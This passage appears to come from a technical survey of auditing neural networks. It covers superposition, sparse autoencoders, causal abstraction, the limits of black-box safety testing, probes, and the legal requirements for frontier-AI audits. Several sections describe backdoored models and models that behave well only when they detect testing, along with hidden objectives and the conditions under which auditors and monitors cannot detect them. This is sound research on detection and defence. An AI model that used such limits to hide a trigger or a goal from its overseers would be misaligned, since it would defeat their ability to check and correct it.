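The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents each feature of its input, such as "this text is in French", by a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. Most features are absent from most inputs, so the network can represent more features than it has neurons. A layer of 768 neurons can fit only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more at nearly right angles. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into a smaller number of neurons and then reproduce the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had neurons.

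Suppose a layer of two neurons represents French by (1, 0), law by (0, 1) and chemistry by (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron responds to both French and chemistry, so neither label alone describes it. An activation of (1, 1) is also ambiguous, because it could come from a French legal text, with both features at strength 1, or from a text about chemistry, with that feature at strength 1.41.

### Finding the fewest features that fit

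An auditor who knows all the directions d1, …, dN can try to write an activation h as a weighted sum

h = z1 d1 + z2 d2 + … + zN dN

with as few non-zero strengths z as possible. In 1995, B. K. Natarajan proved that finding the sparsest sum is NP-hard. A seating problem shows why. A host wants to seat 30 guests at ten tables of three, and has a list of trios who get along. Turn each trio into a direction with 30 entries, which are 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, and let the activation be a row of 30 ones. A sum that equals this row has to involve every guest, so it needs at least ten trios, and ten are enough only if they seat everyone exactly once. Deciding whether such a seating exists is NP-complete.

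The problem becomes easy when the directions are nearly at right angles. The coherence μ is the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring its sign. It is 0 if they are all at right angles and 1 if two of them coincide. If an activation is a sum of k features and

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

then no other sum is as sparse, and linear programming finds the right one quickly.

The threshold is easiest to understand when every active feature has strength 1. The auditor's reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. An active feature contributes 1 to its own reading, and each of the other k − 1 active features can lower that by at most μ. An inactive feature's reading is at most kμ. The auditor can tell the two apart whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which is the same condition as above.

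Take a layer with d = 768 dimensions and N = 24,576 features. However well someone arranges the directions, the coherence is at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

which is about 0.036 here, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. With 14, the reading of an active feature is at least 0.54 and that of an inactive one at most 0.50. With 15, the two ranges overlap. Trying every choice of 14 features instead would mean checking about 3 × 10^50 combinations.

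Learned features can be arranged much less favorably than this. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active feature. But the guarantee is pessimistic because it depends entirely on the worst pair. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that closely aligned features cause no trouble if they are never active on the same input. Average-case results also allow more active features. For random directions, linear programming recovers typical sums of up to roughly d / (2 ln(N/d)) features, about 110 in this example. The directions in a trained model are not random, so this figure is only a rough guide for an auditor.

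### Learning the directions

In practice, the auditor doesn't know the directions and has to learn them from a large collection of activations. This is NP-hard in general too. A sparse autoencoder is a fast method without a guarantee. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps:

- z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), which computes the strength of every feature
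- ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths

The columns of the matrix W_dec are the learned directions. The function σ makes the strengths nonnegative and sets most of them to zero. In the TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest strengths. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with a penalty for using too many features.

The first step calculates all the strengths in one pass, without searching for the sparsest sum. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a separate optimisation for each activation. On 16 artificial datasets, this method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly. On real vision and language models, its directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent across training runs than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

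A sparse autoencoder can also learn the wrong directions when the true features are correlated. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this with artificial data built from known features. When one feature tended to occur together with four others, the autoencoder added part of that feature's direction to theirs. When the feature tended to occur without them, the autoencoder subtracted part of its direction instead. It did not mix the directions when the features were uncorrelated. Features of real text are often correlated, as French and Paris are. An auditor who ablated a mixed feature for Paris would also remove some of the model's information about French.

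### Do two training runs find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model agree on only some of its features, so either the model has no single true set of features or the autoencoders don't find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one run with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two runs shared 30 per cent of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent of 32,768 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine Pythia runs, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

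Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted well when it would be active. The other run had no close counterpart. So an auditor who trains one autoencoder and finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable features) or in almost none (unstable features). Removing unstable features affected the model's next-word predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active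 less often. Descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones.

The unstable features still reflect something real about the model. Their individual directions differ between runs, but together they span much the same region of the activation space. Where this happens, no run's directions are more correct than another's, so an auditor could report the region as a finding but not any single direction within it.

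The difference between 30 and 75 per cent probably has several causes, including the model, the layer and the number of features. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger autoencoders and with more active features, and more agreement with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active at a time and 56 per cent with 128, but almost none with 256. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the paper's predictor, which used six statistics from a single run, identified the stable one 87 per cent of the time.

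*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs and measure it in a standard way. Consistent features could still be wrong, because every run might mix correlated features in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against treating an autoencoder's features as the only correct set.

### When does an algorithm describe a network?

A list of features is not yet an explanation of how the model uses them. Causal abstraction is a way to state precisely that a network carries out a given algorithm. It needs two mappings. The first, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

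τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating its state with the mapping τ gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. τ must also be able to produce every state of the algorithm.

Researchers usually check this with an interchange test. They run the network on a source input and record the activations that are supposed to encode a variable. Then they run it on a different base input with those activations patched in, and make the matching swap in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

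The three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers passes this test for an algorithm that adds half the sum to half the gap. Y3 encodes the sum, and Y1 and Y2 together encode the gap. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 7) as the source, the algorithm combines the base's sum of 8 with the source's gap of 6 and outputs 7. The network also outputs 7 when Y1 = 0, Y2 = 6 and Y3 = 8.

Another algorithm checks whether x1 is at least x2, then outputs x1 if it is and x2 if it isn't. If Y1 and Y2 encode the result of that check, the same swap changes it from "yes" to "no", so the algorithm outputs 3. The network still outputs 7, so the algorithm fails to match it. However, the framework of Geiger and colleagues also allows interventions that change a neuron's rule. If the auditor sets Y1 to zero and makes Y2 equal to x2 − x1, even when that is negative, the network also outputs 3. Whether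 an algorithm matches the network therefore depends on which interventions are allowed.

The definition also limits which values a variable can merge. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, which adds one kind that raises the rate of heart disease to another that lowers it. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect, because the result depends on which kind rises. The paper's projected abstractions allow such variables by treating an intervention on a merged value as a random choice among the values it covers. The result is an average, which could hide the case an auditor cares about.

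### Many explanations pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation standing. They used networks small enough to check nearly everything. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two inputs. They searched in two ways:

- Starting with circuits, they tested every subset of the network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations.
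- Starting with algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that implemented their steps with perfect interchange accuracy. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The second found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

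XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an explanation can pass the tests on it fairly easily. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop beyond four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

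They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. These results don't show how many explanations a language model has, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims there is only one.

Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept several explanations if the auditor only needs to predict or control the model and each explanation makes that possible. This works less well for an auditor who has to monitor or remove a mechanism, because explanations that place it in different neurons call for different actions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

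### A powerful enough mapping fits any algorithm

The mappings in the XOR experiments assign each variable to particular neurons. This is too strict if features are directions, so researchers first convert a layer's activations to new coordinates and look for the variables there. The conversion has to be reversible so that they can swap one coordinate and convert back. It is usually linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations.

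Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the interchange test is meaningless without the restriction to linear mappings. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task is then a perfect match for any algorithm that solves it.

An absurd algorithm for the three-neuron network shows how this can happen. It has a variable for whether x1 is even, and it outputs the larger number if that variable is correct and the smaller one if it is wrong. Without interventions, the variable is always correct, so the algorithm works. The network doesn't check whether any number is even. But for positive whole numbers, its activations determine x1 and x2, so a nonlinear mapping can rewrite the activations as three coordinates: the parity of x1, x1 itself and x2.

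| Run | Coordinates | Y1, Y2, Y3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3), no swap | odd, 5, 3 | 2, 0, 8 | 5 |
| Base (5, 3), parity from (4, 9) | even, 5, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Base (6, 3), no swap | even, 6, 3 | 3, 0, 9 | 6 |
| Base (6, 3), parity from (7, 2) | odd, 6, 3 | 1, 1, 4 | 3 |

No real input produces the coordinates "even, 5, 3", so the mapping's designer can choose which activations they stand for. The values 2, 2, 2 work because they give the output the algorithm requires and no real input produces them either. There are always more unused activations like these, so the mapping can handle every possible swap. The interchange accuracy is therefore 100 per cent, and an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the network computes parity.

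The general proof uses the same idea. It assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, so that a mapping can extract any variable from that layer. It also assumes that every possible output can be produced by some activations in each layer, that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's variables.

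A linear mapping can't do this. If the base stays (5, 3) and the parity comes from (4, 1), (5, 1) and (6, 1) in turn, the output should be 3, then 5, then 3. With a linear mapping, the swapped activations, and therefore the output, would change by equal steps as the source's first number goes from 4 to 5 to 6, so the output could not rise and then fall.

### What happened on real networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists. To see whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as mappings. The first task they tested was deciding whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. With the most complex mapping, even an untrained network with random weights reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy.

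They then took the task in which a language model has to work out who received something, and tested an algorithm that relies on the order of the names. With nonlinear mappings, untrained Pythia models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task at all. This evidence is experimental, because the theorem covers only networks that solve the task.

But the mappings had limits. On the first task, an algorithm that just copies the first item scored about 50 per cent with every kind of mapping, perhaps because the mapping networks were too small. On the task with names, accuracy was low when the test used names that were absent from the mapping's training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose a mapping that has memorised its examples. Testing on new combinations of the same names is a much weaker check, because the mappings passed it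 even for untrained models.

Linear mappings behaved more sensibly. For the largest Pythia model tested, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. But searching only for linear mappings assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are represented nonlinearly. A linear search could miss those, so an auditor who finds no linear match for an algorithm can't rule out that the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and recommend choosing case by case.

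### An assumption that makes the variables unique

Some researchers have tried to recover high-level variables without proposing an algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) assumes that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors, each of which summarises some neurons and passes the summary on to others. In general, more than one set of factors can account for the same connections, since a factor can be split in two without changing anything observable. The paper adds an anchor assumption, which is that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from it.

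Suppose neurons a, b and c influence d, e and f as follows:

- a influences d and e
- b influences d, e and f
- c influences e and f

Inputs a and c have the shortest lists, so they are the input anchors. One factor feeds d and e, the other feeds e and f, and b contributes to both factors. The output anchors are d, which depends only on the first factor, and f, which depends only on the second. Saulus and colleagues prove that under the anchor assumption the factors are unique, apart from their order. Without that assumption, even finding the smallest number of factors that account for the connections is NP-complete.

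The proof determines which neurons belong to each factor, but not the scale for measuring it. It relies on the faithfulness assumption used in structure learning, which deterministic networks violate. The auditor must also know the number of factors in advance.

In simulations where at least some of the rules were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. The match with divisibility by 3 was weaker. It scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, while irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored 0.14 or less. They didn't test whether changing the factors changed the networks' answers, so the evidence that the networks use them is only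 correlational.

### Testing the tests

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, instead compared ways of scoring an explanation. They simulated ten systems with known high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor. They then deliberately broke the explanations and tested how well more than thirty metrics could tell the valid ones from the broken ones. Only metrics based on interventions did so reliably.

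In six further experiments with subtle faults, interchange accuracy detected only two, partly because it compares only the outputs and not the steps in between. Causal Abstraction Error, the new metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, detected all six. It also compares the intermediate variables and disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Disturbing those parts would expose the mistake of calling Y2 irrelevant in the three-neuron network just because it is always zero when x1 is larger.

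For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation. Detecting an explanation that is wrong for a share p of interventions takes on the order of 1/p tests, however large the network is, so rarer errors take more tests to find. The metric also can't rule out a mapping that someone has made complex enough to pass, so Sutter and colleagues' problem remains.

### Certifying what all the candidates agree on

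An auditor may not need a unique explanation if all the remaining ones predict the same effects for the interventions that matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find an allowed intervention, up to some maximum cost, on which two candidates disagree.
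3. Perform it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was among the candidates at the start, every remaining candidate agrees with it on every allowed intervention, including those nobody performed. The second step, deciding whether any intervention below a given cost separates two candidates, is the computationally hard one. It is NP-complete even if every variable is yes-or-no and has at most two direct causes, but it becomes tractable if the auditor changes only a few variables at a time.

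Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that process three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two the network must classify as either 5 or more, or less than 5. In the images the auditor could observe, higher digits were reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network that used only the colours would appear to work perfectly. The auditor could recolour digits or swap them for others.

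In an audit of 18 networks on ten images each, certifying a network's behaviour on an image took an average of 13.6 interventions. For the networks that the candidate models could describe, the candidates included the true model on 96 per cent of images, and every certificate for those images was correct.

The certificates were much less reliable when no candidate was right. Three of the networks had a hidden bypass, so that the component supposed to represent the first digit had no effect on the output. All the candidates wrongly included this effect, so there was no difference between them for the procedure to test. When the auditor could also intervene on that component, and the limit on interventions was high enough to allow swapping a digit, 97 per cent of the runs ended with an invalid certificate. Checking the certificates with twenty random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the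 invalid ones.

The task was also easier because each network was designed with a single unit for each digit. In a language model, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so the auditor would first have to find a mapping between variables and neurons. A certificate would be sound only if the candidate mappings included a correct one.

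## How much does access to the weights help?

Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which makes some goals impossible to achieve. Even with the weights, auditors are left with questions that they can sometimes answer using training data, earlier versions of the model or records of its training.

| Goal | Black-box access | With the weights | With training data and history as well |
|---|---|---|---|
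| Find the parts behind a behaviour | Impossible | Possible, but with no fast way to guarantee the smallest set | Can also show when the parts appeared |
| Prove an explanation | Only by testing every input | Feasible for small networks | Little changes |
| Estimate a frequency | Feasible for common behaviours | Sometimes feasible for rarer ones | May help to calculate frequencies from the weights |
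| Predict an intervention | Changes to the prompt | Changes to any activation | Changes to the training data, by retraining |
| Name the high-level variables | Impossible | Several sets may fit | Can also show when a variable appeared |
| Rule out a hidden fault | Only by testing every input | Impossible in some cases without enormous computing power | Depends on how the fault got in |

Ruling out a hidden fault matters most for safety, and here the weights help less than one might expect.

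### What black-box tests can miss

Suppose a company tests a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and then sells it in snowy regions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies this kind of mismatch between testing and use by comparing two models that behave identically except in one rare context, where only one of them is safe. The context occurs with probability ε in testing and δ in use. It raises the unsafe model's average loss, a measure of harm between 0 and 1, by L.

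A passive evaluator runs m random tests. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them hits the rare context, and the two models then leave identical records. Whatever risk the evaluator reports must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for one of the models the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If the context comes up in 1 in 1,000 tests but in half of real uses, and L is 1, the models' true risks are 0 and 0.5. After 100 tests, the average error is still at least 0.11. It takes 2,996 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the context at least once.

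An adaptive evaluator chooses each query based on earlier answers. The bound for this case is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.0002 with the same numbers. It is small because the rare context in these models is just as rare in use as in testing, so there is little risk to miss. To show that an adaptive evaluator can miss a large risk, Srivastava has to assume that somebody holds secret information about the context and that certain cryptographic problems are hard. Srivastava also warns that these bounds all describe worst-case classes of models and don't imply that typical trained models depend on hidden contexts.

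An auditor with the weights could use a probe, a small program that reads activations and predicts whether the model is in a certain internal state. Srivastava calculates that if the probe is right 95 per cent of the time, about 49,000 inputs from testing and as many from actual use are enough to estimate the risk in use to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence. This number doesn't depend on how rare the context is in testing.

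But the black-box evaluator had no inputs from actual use. Hoeffding's inequality implies that an auditor with about 740 such inputs could get the same accuracy without a probe, by running the model on them and scoring the results. The theorem therefore shows the value of realistic inputs more than that of the weights.

### Can a probe show that something is absent?

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes every observer by a partition that groups together the inputs the observer can't tell apart. A probe is also an observer. If it gives different readings on two inputs, the model must represent them differently, but the model may also represent them differently when the readings are the same. A probe can therefore certify that a distinction is present, but it can certify that one is absent only if it loses no information from the representation it reads.

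In the three-neuron network that outputs the larger of two numbers, a probe that reads only Y1 gets 2 on both (5, 3) and (7, 5). The network still distinguishes these inputs, because Y3 is 8 on the first and 12 on the second. A probe that reads all three neurons gets 2, 0 and 0 on both (−1, −3) and (−2, −4). Since those are all the neurons, the network doesn't distinguish these inputs, and it outputs 1 for both.

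Behavioural tests have the same limitation. A model that can't distinguish two inputs has to treat them alike, so it fails any test that requires different answers. But a model that can distinguish them may still answer as if it couldn't. Good results therefore give a lower bound on what a model can distinguish, but poor results don't give an upper bound unless the auditor assumes that the model is cooperating. No behavioural test could distinguish a weak model from a strong one that copied it exactly. Adding another monitor helps only if it distinguishes some inputs that all the existing monitors treat as the same.

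These results concern distinctions, which are necessary but not sufficient for an ability. For example, a language model that can repeat its input word for word distinguishes all inputs from one another, even if it can do nothing else. Mahran also proves only that a suitable imitation exists, and a real model might be unable to work it out. Even a lossless probe compares only the inputs that the auditor runs. Extending the comparison to all inputs requires a verifier, with the computation that involves.

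### A game between an attacker and a defender

Someone may also deliberately plant a fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these faults can't be detected by any efficient method, even with access to all the weights.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define the task as a game about a class of functions that answer yes or no:

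1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

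The defender has a full description of the function and can see its outputs on random inputs. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins nearly every time. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable fault.

Suppose each function in the class outputs "yes" for numbers above some cut-off and "no" otherwise, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the original cut-off is 0.5, an attacker who wants to change the output at 0.7 has to move the cut-off past 0.7, which changes the output for at least 20 per cent of inputs. If the attacker can change the output for at most a fraction ε = 0.001 of inputs, the attack can succeed only when the trigger falls within 0.001 of the cut-off, which has a probability of 0.002.

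### Defending by learning

Richer classes give the attacker more options. A standard measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off accepts a smaller number and rejects a larger one. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

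Christiano and colleagues prove that the VC dimension determines defence in much the same way. With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50 per cent, which is the chance of losing by guessing.

The defender does this by relearning the function from random samples of its answers. A small enough sample probably includes no input on which the original and altered functions differ. The defender uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspect input, then takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote contradicts the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender wins at least 98 per cent of games using samples of about 200,000 answers each.

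This strategy uses only examples of inputs and outputs and knowledge of the function's class, so access to the weights does not help.

### When defending is easier than learning

The learning step can take exponential time. If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can use a fast learning algorithm instead, so the class is also efficiently defendable.

A defender can win even when no fast method can learn the functions from examples, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Random functions cannot be learned quickly this way, but any two in a large collection differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no altered function that differs from the original on only a few inputs, and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for ordinary programs if there are one-way functions, which are easy to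 compute but hard to reverse.

Decision trees are a more natural example of easy defence. A decision tree checks one yes-or-no variable at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 2^k reaches a given leaf at depth k. The defender counts the variables the tree checks for the suspect input and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the altered tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion). If both trees tested fewer than 20 variables on the trigger, their outputs for it would depend on at most 38 variables. At least one input in 2^38 would match the trigger on all of these, and the two trees would differ on every such input, exceeding the limit. So at least one tree must test 20 or more variables on the trigger. It is seldom the original tree, because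 a random input gets that deep with a probability of at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1 per cent. A defender who rejects every input that requires 20 or more tests is wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

The check takes one run of the tree, whereas Christiano and colleagues knew of no fast way to learn such trees from random examples alone. Access to the internals does help here, because you can't tell from the output how many questions led to it. They call a defence "mechanistic" if it exploits a function's structure in this way, but they have few examples. For logical formulas, a monitor that looks for unusual inputs at each gate can miss a trigger.

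### Functions that no fast defender can protect

Suppose one-way functions exist and an efficient program can obfuscate any circuit, hiding how it works. Then the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits is not efficiently defendable, meaning that any fast defender will do hardly better than guessing against some attacker.

A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every game used in the proof, because ε is far smaller than the reciprocal of the VC dimension. The circuit's description contains enough information to recognise the trigger, but extracting that information takes too much computation.

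Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof, although a trained network might be obscure in a looser sense. They study the game as an analogy for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because nothing ensures that such a model's trigger is random. A defence that relies on learning is also less reassuring when a similar learning process caused the problem.

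### What the training history adds

An auditor who suspects such a model may have access to its entire training history, which Christiano and colleagues suggest could be enough to detect the trigger despite any obfuscation. In their counterexample, the defender would succeed easily if given one piece of secret information from the function's construction.

A more definite result covers faults that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that in this case a defender can reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. The training procedure must have learned the rule from labelled examples to install it, so a defender who knows the procedure can run it again on a similar set of examples. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it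 is too hard for any fast method to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. With a rule chosen to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed at about the chance level of 50 per cent.

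The defender still needs the labelled examples, and having the weights doesn't guarantee they can get them. An existing search method found good enough examples when the rule combined up to eight conditions, but mostly failed when the rule combined ten. The theorem also doesn't cover faults introduced in other ways, such as by editing the weights directly.

Some practical evidence also favours wider access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes an auditing game in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without data access, but this comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

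### Removing a fault without finding it

A user who can't detect a fault may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

Their approach builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 20 + 30, a user can pick a random number, say 17, have the program compute 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly 50, even if the program gives the wrong answer for 20 + 30 itself.

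Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a quantity, when the true quantity is close to a linear function of the inputs. To correct the prediction for a suspect input, they pick two random points on a line through it, so that each point by itself looks like an ordinary random input. They then extrapolate linearly from the model's predictions at those points to get a new prediction for the suspect input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted point.

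The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables, n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. But errors can grow by a factor of 20n, so with 100 variables, keeping the final error below 1 requires a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs. Similar methods work for polynomials. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, a different method produces an entire clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time.

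The guarantee is that the result will be essentially the same whether or not the model had a fault, and that it will be accurate on average, though not necessarily right for every input. The user can check the model's average accuracy beforehand, but generally has to assume that the true answers follow one of these simple patterns. That may be reasonable for some prediction tasks, but good replies from a chatbot follow no such pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. All their methods need only black-box access.

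### What auditors get and what the rules presume

Governments are starting to call for outside audits, though not necessarily of a model's internals. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor must get whatever access is reasonably necessary.

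The access an auditor needs depends on the question being asked. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a compliance audit, in which the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially met the Act's requirements. The auditor can judge much of this from documents and interviews. A developer might pass by carrying out every risk assessment it promised, even if none of them could detect a hidden fault.

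Six US AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

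Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural testing can't verify some of the claims that governments now want developers to support. Tests can show that a model has a capability or put bounds on its bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that behaves well only during tests produces the same test results as one that always behaves well. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks, and compared the access needed for the evidence each one accepts with the access independent auditors can usually get. They call the shortfall the audit gap. Their ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts.

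Under one proposal, developers would voluntarily give auditors three kinds of internal evidence for specific claims, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. These are a probe, a patching experiment that identifies the components behind the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent auditor would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome either way. The proposal describes some of this as feasible for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

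Seth and Sankarapu also answer the objection that AI could perhaps rely on testing combined with structured safety arguments, as aviation and medicine do. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail far better than how AI systems fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. They would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without any evidence from inside the model.

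Seth and Sankarapu think the most serious objection is that internal evidence could be just as fragile. A probe may give reproducible results without measuring anything that the model's safety depends on. Under Mahran's argument, a probe that finds no hidden objective also usually doesn't prove there is none. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between the three kinds of evidence will make up for the weaknesses of each. They want governments to narrow the claims that developers have to support if auditors can't reliably reproduce the evidence.

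## Are trained networks as hard to audit as the worst cases?

The main objection to the hardness theorems is that nobody needs to audit the networks in their proofs. Theorists chose the weights of those networks by hand to encode friendships or logical formulas. Developers train networks to predict text or recognise pictures, which may make them much easier to audit.

### Easy formulas with millions of variables

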